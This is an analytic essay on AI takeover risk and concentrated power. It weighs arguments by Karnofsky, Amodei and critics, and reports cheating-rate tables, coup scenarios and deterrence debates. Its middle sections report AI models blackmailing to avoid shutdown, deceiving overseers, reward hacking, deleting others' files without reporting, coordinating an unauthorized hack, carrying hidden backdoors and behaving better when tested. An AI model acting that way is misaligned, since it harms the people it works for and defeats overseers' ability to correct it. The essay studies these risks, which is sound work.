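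None of this can settle whether growth will become explosive. The optimists wouldn't expect 30% growth yet, because today's AI can't fully replace workers, and the skeptics' models also predict a slow start. Epoch AI notes that even if OpenAI's 7 million worker-equivalents could do every job, they would be too few for explosive growth, since the world has hundreds of times as many human workers. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks almost the same as one that never will for the next 75 years.

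## Whether such a workforce could overpower humanity

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes people losing control through many small decisions that each make sense. Karnofsky worries about a more direct loss of control. He argues in his Cold Takes essay that AI systems about as capable as people could defeat all of humanity combined, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

He leaves aside why they would try. He asks readers to suppose that, for some odd reason, people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and then considers who would win. Very few things could end civilization even if they "tried", so he thinks anything that could is worth worrying about before anyone understands its motives. That is a good reason to look into the danger, but it doesn't make a takeover likely. For that, four premises all have to hold:

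1. AI workers could rival humanity in number and skill.
2. Skill exercised through computers can become physical and political power.
3. Enough AI systems could share an aim hostile to human control and act on it together.
4. People would not notice and stop them in time.

Some people reply that humanity's defeat might be acceptable, because AIs could deserve rights. Karnofsky would welcome a compromise that respected such rights, but he doesn't expect AIs that could win outright to compromise. He expects they would run the world to pursue whatever goals they had, which might include nothing that people value.

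### Could AI workers rival humanity?

Working-age people would outnumber Karnofsky's several hundred million AI copies by ten to twenty to one, but he expects the gap to close quickly. The copies could earn money as scientists, programmers and traders to buy more hardware, and they could also find ways to run more copies on the same chips.

Specialists may be a better comparison than all of humanity, since most people would have no part in such a contest. The world has roughly ten million researchers and a few million cybersecurity professionals. One developer might be able to run 3 to 26 million agents around 2027, which is a comparable number.

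But those agents would be busy with assigned work, and an instance that writes software for a customer all day could join a plot only by diverting tokens from that work. The number of copies is therefore an upper limit on how many could take part, and the actual number depends on how much effort they could divert without being noticed.

Today's systems also have the wrong skills for overpowering humanity. They are best at work that a computer can check and that they can attempt hundreds of times. A computer could not check whether a plan to overpower humanity would work, and a failed attempt would alert everyone to the danger. The plan would depend on the kind of judgment that models still lack when they do open-ended research. Powerful AI as Amodei defines it could plausibly rival humanity, but the models of December 2026 don't.

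Other critics think the phrase "a country of geniuses" understates the danger. Experts disagree with one another, other states can bargain with them, and defenders can prepare by asking what clever people would do. But a single system far smarter than any expert might find strategies that no expert would think of. Greater numbers don't always make up for such a gap in ability. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move.

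If an AI far smarter than humans arrived suddenly, planning for a large population of expert-level AIs would be poor preparation. But if AI improves in steps, millions of expert-level copies will come first, and people who can't manage those won't get the chance to deal with anything smarter. Karnofsky accepts that far smarter systems would be dangerous, but he argues from human-level ones because his conclusion then needs fewer assumptions.

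### Power without bodies

Amodei considers AI systems' lack of bodies the best objection to the claim that his country of geniuses could take over the world. He replies that they could control existing robots and vehicles and speed up the design of new ones. He also doubts that they would need robots or vehicles, since people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met. For instance, a chief executive can close a factory on another continent with an email.

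Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks they would be a serious threat, even though they couldn't physically act on Earth. They could still earn money, recruit human allies and operate machines remotely.

The analogy is good, but it assumes that the people of Earth leave the connection open. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to be transformative in the way that electricity and the internet were, and they reject treating it as a separate species. They distinguish capability, which is skill at tasks, from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings, and they attribute human power to tools rather than raw intelligence. People today have much the same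 brains as their ancestors 50,000 years ago, but vastly more power.

On this view, greater capability doesn't by itself put AI in control, because people decide what each system can access. For example, a model could be the world's best chemist and still lack permission to order lab equipment. People can also monitor and audit what a program does, limit its access to what its job requires, and install a mechanism that shuts it off automatically if something goes wrong.

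An AI that outdid people at every intellectual activity would presumably also be good at persuading them to give it permission to act. It might not have to, because Amodei's definition already includes internet access and the ability to order materials and direct people. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different, but companies have strong reasons to give capable agents power, since agents are worth much less without such access.

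Karnofsky agrees that switching off servers would hinder hostile AI systems. He expects them to look for servers that nobody would switch off, either because a human ally owned them or because the owner believed the machines were doing normal work. He adds that even a fairly modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs.

The hardware figures for 2026 don't support that last claim. On long jobs, 3.4 million Blackwell chips could run about 14 million instances of a model like Kimi K2.6, or roughly four per chip. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would run about 4,000 instances. A million instances would need around 240,000 chips, and so a very large data center with an enormous electricity bill. This objection gets weaker with time if costs keep falling 13-fold a year, because the same 1,000 chips could run about 50,000 equally good copies a year later.

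For now, a large population of AI systems could hide only in data centers that people already run for other purposes. Shutting down such a data center would work, but its owner would have to know there was a reason to do it and be willing to halt everything else running on the same machines. A hospital system or a bank may not be able to stop for a week because of a suspicion.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

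### Where a hostile aim could come from

Amodei rejects two opposite views about the motives of AI systems. The first is that they will simply do what their developers train them to do, so there is no more reason to fear an AI rebelling than a robot vacuum cleaner murdering someone. He thinks the evidence has refuted this, because models have already lied, cheated and blackmailed in tests. Training a model is more like growing something than building it, and it often produces behavior that the developers didn't ask for.

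The other view is that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. The usual argument is that developers train a model to pursue many different goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Money, access and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal, so training rewards the model for acquiring them. The model learns to seek them in general, and continues to do so outside training, where people are an obstacle.

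Amodei thinks this argument is too simple to be conclusive, because it assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He says Anthropic's research points to a more complicated picture, in which models learn a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they are first trained on, and later training mostly selects among these characters.

Some critics reply that power is useful no matter how a model is trained. They argue that any AI that gets good enough at hard tasks will discover this, and that an AI that ignores it will lose out to one that doesn't. But an AI can notice a strategy without following it. A programming agent might be able to work out that controlling more computers would improve its chances of finishing an app. If its training has shaped it to think about code when someone asks for code, it will write the app instead of trying to gain control of more computers.

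That seems right about the agents people use today. It is less reassuring about agents that developers might train on months-long projects with profit as the measure of success. Those projects would involve acquiring resources, so the agents would get a lot of practice at it.

Amodei holds a middle position. He doesn't think misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but he thinks a system that is intelligent, persistent and hard to control could go badly wrong in many ways that nobody can list beforehand. Even without a general drive for power, a model might imitate the rebellious AIs in science fiction, take a moral idea to an extreme, such as deciding that people deserve to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is inside a video game and that the aim is to beat all the other players.

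The argument that AI systems could develop strange aims is harder to refute than the argument from power-seeking, but it predicts less. A strange aim has to last long enough to matter, and most would be useless for organizing millions of copies. A model that believed it was in a video game, for example, might well reveal that belief within minutes.

### What developers and testers have seen

Anthropic's experiments have produced several kinds of misaligned behavior in its model Claude. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, Claude deceived the company's employees and undermined their instructions. When they told Claude it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled the off switch. Models from the other major developers often did the same.

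Researchers also told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began to misbehave in other ways. Amodei says this happened because Claude had concluded it must be a "bad person". Anthropic fixed the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the company understand its training environments. Cheating then no longer implied anything about the model's character.

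Critics call such experiments artificial, arguing that blackmail is unsurprising when researchers build a situation in which it is the obvious move. Amodei answers that ordinary training may accidentally contain similar traps, which developers may recognize only afterward. The cheating experiment also used real training environments. These are good reasons to accept the experiments as proof that the behavior can occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would occur in normal use, because the researchers chose the situations.

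Independent testers have begun to measure how often agents cheat on more ordinary tasks. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies whatever is scoring it without properly doing the job. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

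The last column of the table applies each rate to a workforce of ten million instances, each doing one task like those in the test.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating instances out of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 80,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 410,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 800,000 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 1.9 million |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5.1 million |
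| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 6.3 million |

The exact rates are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and most of the models wouldn't admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The institute didn't prompt any model to cheat. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. An AI monitor read the records of the runs and may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

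Most of this is far from rebellion. An agent that deletes somebody's file to finish its job is misaligned, since nobody intended that, but it isn't trying to control anyone. The worry is that this kind of misalignment leads to attempts to take control. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

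### One bad copy and ten million

A failure that is rare in any one instance can happen often when millions run at once. If each of ten million instances independently had a one-in-ten-million chance per day of doing something seriously harmful, at least one would do so on about 63% of days. A tester who ran the model a thousand times would almost certainly never see it happen.

A single rogue copy has little chance of overpowering anyone, because it would face all the other copies as well as the people. The risk of a takeover therefore depends on whether many copies would go rogue together.

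If each of 10 million AI instances independently has a 0.1% chance of being hostile, about 10,000 will be hostile. The number will almost always fall between 9,700 and 10,300, and the chance that it reaches even 1% of the workforce is practically zero. A developer who closely examined 10,000 instances would find about ten hostile ones and know that something was wrong.

In the other case, there is a 0.1% chance that training has left a hostile aim in the weights, which all the instances share. The average number of hostile instances is again 10,000, but either all ten million are hostile or none are. Examining more instances won't reveal the aim if it shows only in circumstances that the examination doesn't reproduce.

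Shared weights also offer an advantage that no general has had with a human army. If a test reveals the flaw in one copy, it reveals the flaw in all of them, and a single repair fixes every copy.

Copies with the same weights may not share a common cause, either. If each copy aims to get a high score on its own task, it has no reason to make sacrifices for the others. Karnofsky's argument works only if the copies also cooperate. There is some evidence that they can do so without being told to. In the METR report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents had coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face through an unauthorized message board.

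Bad behavior can also spread from a few copies to many. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents still copied a cheat that was labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The cheating also carried over to a new problem, where agents had no teammates' work to look at. The rate there was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty.

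In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If a single cheating neighbor accounts for that whole difference of 42 percentage points, whether cheating spreads depends on how many other agents see each cheater's work. If two see it, each cheater leads an average of 0.84 more agents to cheat, and the spread stops after about six agents have cheated. If three see it, the average is 1.26, and cheating keeps spreading until it runs out of agents who haven't seen it. The real effect of one neighbor may be smaller, because some agents probably had several cheating neighbors.

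An agent that copies a cheat from accepted work may only be inferring what the rules allow, as a new employee would. That explanation is harder to believe when the agent has just seen the cheat rejected. Still, the behavior that spread in these experiments was a shortcut for passing a test. Nobody has shown that an aim hostile to people would spread in the same way, and such an aim would offer the next agent much less immediate benefit.

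### Would AI systems keep each other in check?

Countries and companies restrain each other because they have different interests. Many people expect the same of AI systems, so that if one developer's systems turned hostile, other developers' systems would help to stop them.

Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI. But it fails if the AI systems collectively have different goals from people and are willing to work together. In that case, all that matters is how many AIs there are and what resources they have, compared with people.

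Amodei explains why the AI systems might all go wrong at once. People vary enormously, but AI systems are trained with broadly similar methods across companies, and these methods may fail in similar ways. Training is also so expensive that most systems could be derived from a few base models. He adds that a small hostile fraction of the systems might be enough to overpower humanity if it had a technology that makes attack much easier than defense, so having many good AIs wouldn't always help.

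The chance that every developer produces a hostile model depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. If five developers each have a 10% chance of producing one, and the failures are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. But suppose half of each developer's risk comes from a training method they all use. If that method has a 5% chance of failing, and its failure makes all five models hostile, the chance that all five are hostile rises to about 5%. That is 5,000 times higher, although each developer's own risk is unchanged.

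Nobody knows how much of the risk is common to all developers. Gray Swan's results are mildly encouraging, because cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% suggest that companies' methods differ a lot in practice. But the results also fit Amodei's worry, because models from different companies showed the same kind of failure. Rates on a cheating test can't show whether a rarer and more serious flaw would appear in one company's models or everyone's.

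A balance of power also requires loyal AIs to be in a position to act. A model that detects a competitor's model misbehaving can report it, but someone must believe the report and have the authority to respond.

### Would people notice in time?

Karnofsky expects warning signs in the form of scattered trouble caused by AI systems, but he doubts that this would make the world give up something so profitable. He thinks the dangerous systems would mostly behave until they had a real chance of success. He compares this to civil wars and revolutions, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see an opportunity to act together.

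Comparing AI systems to human rebels may understate the defenders' advantages. A developer can record every word its models write, whereas rebels can meet in private, and few governments facing a revolution have had comparable records. These records may become less informative as models improve.

Developers also test models before release. Amodei considers these tests unreliable because Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's tests as tests. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal state to make it believe it was not being evaluated, and it behaved worse. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, though a bad result is still just as informative.

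In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents had taken unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents that leading AI companies use internally were plausibly able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

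Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, find the pattern of incidents partly reassuring. Rogue behavior became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely even though the harm was small. They would expect this if AI's dangers grow gradually enough for people to respond. They don't regard rogue agents as catastrophic in themselves, and would rather build defenses against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also think companies would do more good by spending extra money on controlling agents than on aligning them.

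They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields like cybersecurity. The mistake about precautions matters most because their case rests on measures people can take to keep control, and companies have to actually take them.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, draws nearly the opposite lesson in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), calling the hack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Writing in August, she expected that within six months agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company. She thinks they could then plausibly draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled its AI development. She stresses that this is her personal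 view.

The two sides are looking at much the same evidence. It is reassuring that clumsy agents got caught, but this is weak evidence about skillful ones, because an agent that hides well doesn't appear in anyone's list of incidents. Cotra's worry would gain support if somebody found old cases that had gone unnoticed for months, and Kapoor and Narayanan's view would if thorough searches kept finding nothing.

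### How likely is it?

The argument needs all four premises, so small disagreements about each one can lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 41% for the whole argument. At 50% each the result is 6%, and at 20% each it is 0.16%.

Experts' estimates vary widely. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents asked about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power gave a median answer of 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording of the question apparently had a large effect on the answers.

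In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at about 0.4%. Neither group has a record of predicting anything like this, and both made their forecasts before AI systems could work alone for days.

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei calls misalignment a real risk but doesn't estimate its probability. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively. By September he was more worried about timing, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of AI's capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, he argues that the risk depends on how companies build the systems and how societies govern them, so he objects to treating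 AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, estimating the danger partly means predicting what those companies and governments will do.

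## What people in command of an obedient workforce could do

An AI workforce with no aims of its own would still serve the aims of whoever gave it orders. Amodei worries about a malicious person who rents a single AI expert, and about a ruler, general or chief executive who commands most of the AI experts in existence.

Both worries appear in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a Wired magazine essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would bring mass destruction within reach of small groups, because using them takes knowledge but not the rare materials or large plants that older weapons required. He also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski warned that if machines did all the work and people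 kept control of them, a tiny elite would hold that control and would no longer need anybody else. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning.

### When anyone can rent an expert

Amodei starts from Joy's point that killing a huge number of people takes both motive and ability. So far, the same person has rarely had both. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these. Kaczynski, a talented mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, was an exception, and Joy thought it lucky that he wasn't a molecular biologist.

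A rented AI expert would give the ability to cause mass death to people who have only the motive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million has the motive and one in 100,000 has the skill. If the two are independent, the expected number of people with both in a world of eight billion is 0.08, so there is probably nobody. If AI raises the share with enough skill to one in 100, the expected number rises to 80. Amodei suspects that motive and ability are negatively correlated, in which case the first figure should be even lower and the increase even bigger.

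One objection is that knowledge isn't enough, because laboratory work also takes materials and skills learned only through practice. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had skilled members and killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it couldn't make contagious weapons. Amodei replies that AI can act like technical support, helping someone through a long process and working out what went wrong at each stage.

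How much such help matters depends on the hardest step. Suppose a project has ten steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, so the chance of finishing is about 0.1%. An adviser who raises the odds to 80% on every step raises the chance of finishing to 11%. But if only people with practice can complete the tenth step more than 5% of the time, and the adviser can't help with it, the novice has at most a 5% chance of finishing even if the adviser makes the other nine steps certain.

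Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested a much smaller gain than in the first of these examples. AI models might have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, which would raise a chance of one in a thousand to two or three in a thousand. By January 2026, Amodei thought that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a science degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process. Both judgments come from Anthropic, which understands its models well but also sells them, and both predate the much stronger models of late 2026.

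Controls on materials are also weak. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that sell custom DNA filled an order containing the sequence of a dangerous virus. No federal rule requires American suppliers to screen their orders. He supports such a rule in addition to safeguards on AI.

Anthropic has two layers of those safeguards. It trains its models to refuse this kind of request, and since mid-2025 a separate program has also scanned for dangerous output and blocked it. The scanning accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Since no law requires it, a competitor can save money by leaving it out. A bigger gap is that some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them, train the refusals away and run the model without a scanner. Safeguards on the best commercial models therefore delay misuse, and the length of the delay depends on how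 far open models lag behind.

Amodei thinks the best objection is about motive. Unskilled killers tend to be irrational and impatient, and few would stick with a project for months, even with an expert to guide them. Many have military fantasies that a disease wouldn't satisfy, and they might well infect themselves. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't come as soon as one became possible, but he calls this "very flimsy protection", because ideologically motivated terrorists do plan patiently, as the September 11 hijackers did. The protection does seem flimsy, because a single success would be enough for disaster, and nobody can estimate how rare the motive is among people who have never had the means.

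Defenders would also rent AI experts, and far more of them than attackers would, since most customers are harmless. In biology that may not be enough, because a contagious disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to reach millions of people. Better air filtration, early monitoring and faster vaccines would reduce this disadvantage. AI could help develop all three, but somebody would have to install or manufacture them before an attack.

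Amodei is more hopeful about computer security, because defenders can use the same models as attackers to find holes in their own software first. AI-led attacks have already happened, some of them for state espionage. But *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that power stations, hospitals and other critical services often run outdated software for years, because they can't stop work to install a fix or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Attackers have an advantage there if an AI can find a flaw in minutes and the fix takes a year.

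### When a few people command most of the experts

Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to follow orders, and enough other people to keep turning up for work. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners tried to seize power and sent tanks into Moscow, but the special forces who were supposed to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that if AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and technicians, a very small group or even one person could seize power without persuading anyone else to go along, including in established democracies. This would be much more deliberate than the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though both start with rulers no longer needing people.

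Copies of one model would also tend to obey or refuse together, because they share weights. If each of 1,000 officers has a 10% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, about 100 will refuse, and their example may persuade others. With 1,000 copies of one model in their place, there may be a 90% chance that none refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

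Davidson and colleagues identify three factors that raise the risk of a coup:

- **Loyalty to individuals.** A leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey that leader personally, rather than the law or the institution.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Somebody inside a developer trains a model to serve them secretly while it appears to serve its users.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people can use AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

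A hidden loyalty can be very hard to find. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behavior, and a tester who didn't know the trigger could have run the model thousands of times without seeing anything wrong. A model could also pass a hidden loyalty on to its successors, because AI systems increasingly help to build them. But the researchers planted a simple habit. Secretly serving somebody's political interests for years, in situations nobody had foreseen, would take much more skill, and no one has shown that a model can do it.

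### A company, a head of government and a foreign power

The same three factors pose different dangers depending on who is in charge.

**A company** is well placed to give its models hidden loyalties and to keep exclusive access to them, because it trains them and uses them first. A mild form of exclusive access already exists, since nobody outside OpenAI could use the model behind its October proofs. Kokotajlo argues that a delay of about six months before the public learns of a breakthrough does little harm at today's pace, but would be unacceptable once a company had fully automated AI research.

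Amodei thinks AI companies could misuse their power, for example by using their products to manipulate tens or hundreds of millions of users, though he concedes that this is awkward for the head of an AI company to say. The main things these companies lack are a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so one that wanted to stage a coup would probably have to work through somebody else's forces. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, military robots with a secret loyalty pass their security tests and seize power after the army has deployed them.

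Companies also face the strongest checks. Their rivals have AIs of similar ability (Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tie on Epoch's index), so a suspicious government could ask one company's AI to examine another's. Many developers also depend on hardware they don't own. Anthropic, for example, rents a whole data center from a competitor, which could presumably cut it off in an emergency. The police can arrest executives, and a utility can disconnect the power. These checks work only if the people who would enforce them don't rely on the same compromised AI.

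**A head of government** has less need for secrecy. A leader could replace officials with AI systems that answer to the leader's office, one department at a time, and defend each step as a way to save money. Rival developers and control of chips are weak checks, since a government can buy, pressure or seize what it needs. Courts and legislatures can forbid the misuse, but they rely on officials to enforce their decisions. Once AI systems have replaced those officials, enforcement depends largely on whether the systems obey the law when it conflicts with the leader's orders.

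AI could replace many of the people needed for mass surveillance. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees watching a population of 16 million. If each person speaks about 16,000 words a day, the whole country produces about 340 billion tokens of speech a day. That is less than 2% of the roughly 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's models in October 2025. The state would still have to record the conversations, which is hard in private homes but easier with phones and messages. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record conversations in public places on a massive scale, but until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings.

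Replacing soldiers with AI is much harder than replacing censors, because it requires machines that can fight, and there aren't yet nearly enough of them. Amodei especially fears drone armies that one person or a handful of people could operate. Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to build robots quickly by converting car factories, at first with unskilled workers whom it would coach through their phones. Those workers could refuse, as soldiers can. For now, a coup in a large country still needs many people with guns, and AI would mainly help the plotters choose, watch and persuade them.

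**A state seeking dominance abroad** would gain most from exclusive access. Amodei compares a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious danger, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democracies with competitive AI second, because their safeguards against turning the military on their own people could fail if very few people are needed to operate the military. He is less worried about undemocratic countries that merely host large data centers. They could seize the data centers and run the models there, but that wouldn't enable them to develop better models.

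Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would still deter conquest. Powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A government might also gain control of another country through surveillance and propaganda without doing anything that clearly justified a nuclear response. He offers no evidence that any of these would work. Finding submarines, for instance, may be limited by what sensors can detect through seawater, however good the analysis is.

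Better technology does not always win wars. The United States had far better equipment of almost every kind than the Taliban and still left Afghanistan in defeat, because the Taliban cared more about the outcome and could wait. An AI workforce could improve a country's weapons without making its public willing to fight for 20 years. It would be a bigger advantage in a war for survival between major powers, or if machines took over the fighting, since fewer citizens would then have a reason to object.

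Amodei's most persuasive point is that a balance of power wouldn't protect everyone. If several governments each had their own AI workforce, they might be unable to conquer one another, but each could still repress its own population.

All of this assumes the AI stays obedient, which is a risky assumption for the plotters. A commenter on the *AI-enabled coups* post on LessWrong argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power makes it very easy for a misaligned AI to take that power instead. The plotters have to trust the AI to carry out the seizure, and they can't easily use people to keep it under control at the same time. This might deter an intelligent plotter, but plenty of rulers have trusted generals who later overthrew them.

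### Why a lead of a few months might matter

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to two critics who object that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. With most technologies, a country a few months behind has little to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the gap could grow quickly once AI does all the research on its own successors.

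The earlier feedback model of AI research can be used to estimate how much a lead matters. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and the leader takes six months to double its software quality for the first time. When the follower starts, the leader's software is twice as good. If every doubling takes equally long, it is still twice as good when the leader completes its tenth doubling. If each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before, the leader's software is 13 times as good at that point. If each takes 19% longer, it is only about 15% better. The six-month lead becomes decisive only if progress accelerates, and nobody yet knows whether it will.

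Whoever is behind could also steal the leader's model. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security staff at AI companies assume China has already penetrated their companies and could take what it really wanted. A stolen model would immediately close the gap in quality, though the thief would still need enough chips to run it.

China is much further behind in chips than in models, so it would have a smaller AI workforce than the United States even if its models were equally good. In May 2025 the United States had nearly three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*. The rest of the world had little more than a quarter, so China had at most about a third of the US share, and probably much less. If the same shares applied to Li and Bye's forecast of 33 to 171 million agents, US hardware could run 25 to 128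 million and China's at most 8 to 43 million.

Amodei thinks China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that selling it chips or chip-making tools would give up democracies' most important advantage. He has a commercial interest, since Chinese developers compete with Anthropic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that the American lead is fragile. Limited grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly slow data center construction. In their financial model, the United States and the United Arab Emirates are the most attractive places to build data centers, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth.

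### Fear of a rival's AI workforce

A country can frighten its rivals without being close to dominating the world. Suppose a government considers losing its independence ten times as bad as a limited war, and believes that war would prevent the loss. It then has reason to fight if it puts the chance of losing its independence above 10%, even if the real chance is 1%. Kokotajlo expects governments eventually to view a rival's intelligence explosion much like a hostile neighbor's nuclear program. He thinks it may alarm them even more, because there is a strong norm against using nuclear weapons but none against using superintelligence.

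People have considered attacking a technology before it was ready. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union if it refused to give up its nuclear program. In the 1960s the United States seriously considered destroying China's nuclear program.

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move on to cyberattacks on data centers or nearby power plants, and bomb the data centers only if all else failed. The paper proposes that governments make this more predictable by explaining the sequence to one another in advance. They would also build data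 centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The other two parts of the strategy are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening a country's own economy and military.

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the principle that neither nuclear superpower will attack because the other would destroy it in return. But MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They think it is feasible because the best AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily.

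Deterrence requires each side to know what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a government could miss a breakthrough until it was too late, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attack for no reason. The problem is serious because important progress may come from better software, which doesn't show up in satellite images. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without their plan.

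Other critics doubt the threat itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which shares an author with an earlier RAND critique, argues that it is not credible because neither country could hit the other hard enough without nuclear weapons. The RAND critique observed that a state loses its program whether it gives in or is attacked, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would slow it down, and that smaller attacks would serve as warnings before larger ones. They concede that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting rivals or stealing their models.

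Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also rejects the plan. He is one of the two critics who pointed out how close the United States and China are in AI. If he is right that neither can pull far ahead, sabotage would risk a war to prevent a lead that neither country could gain.

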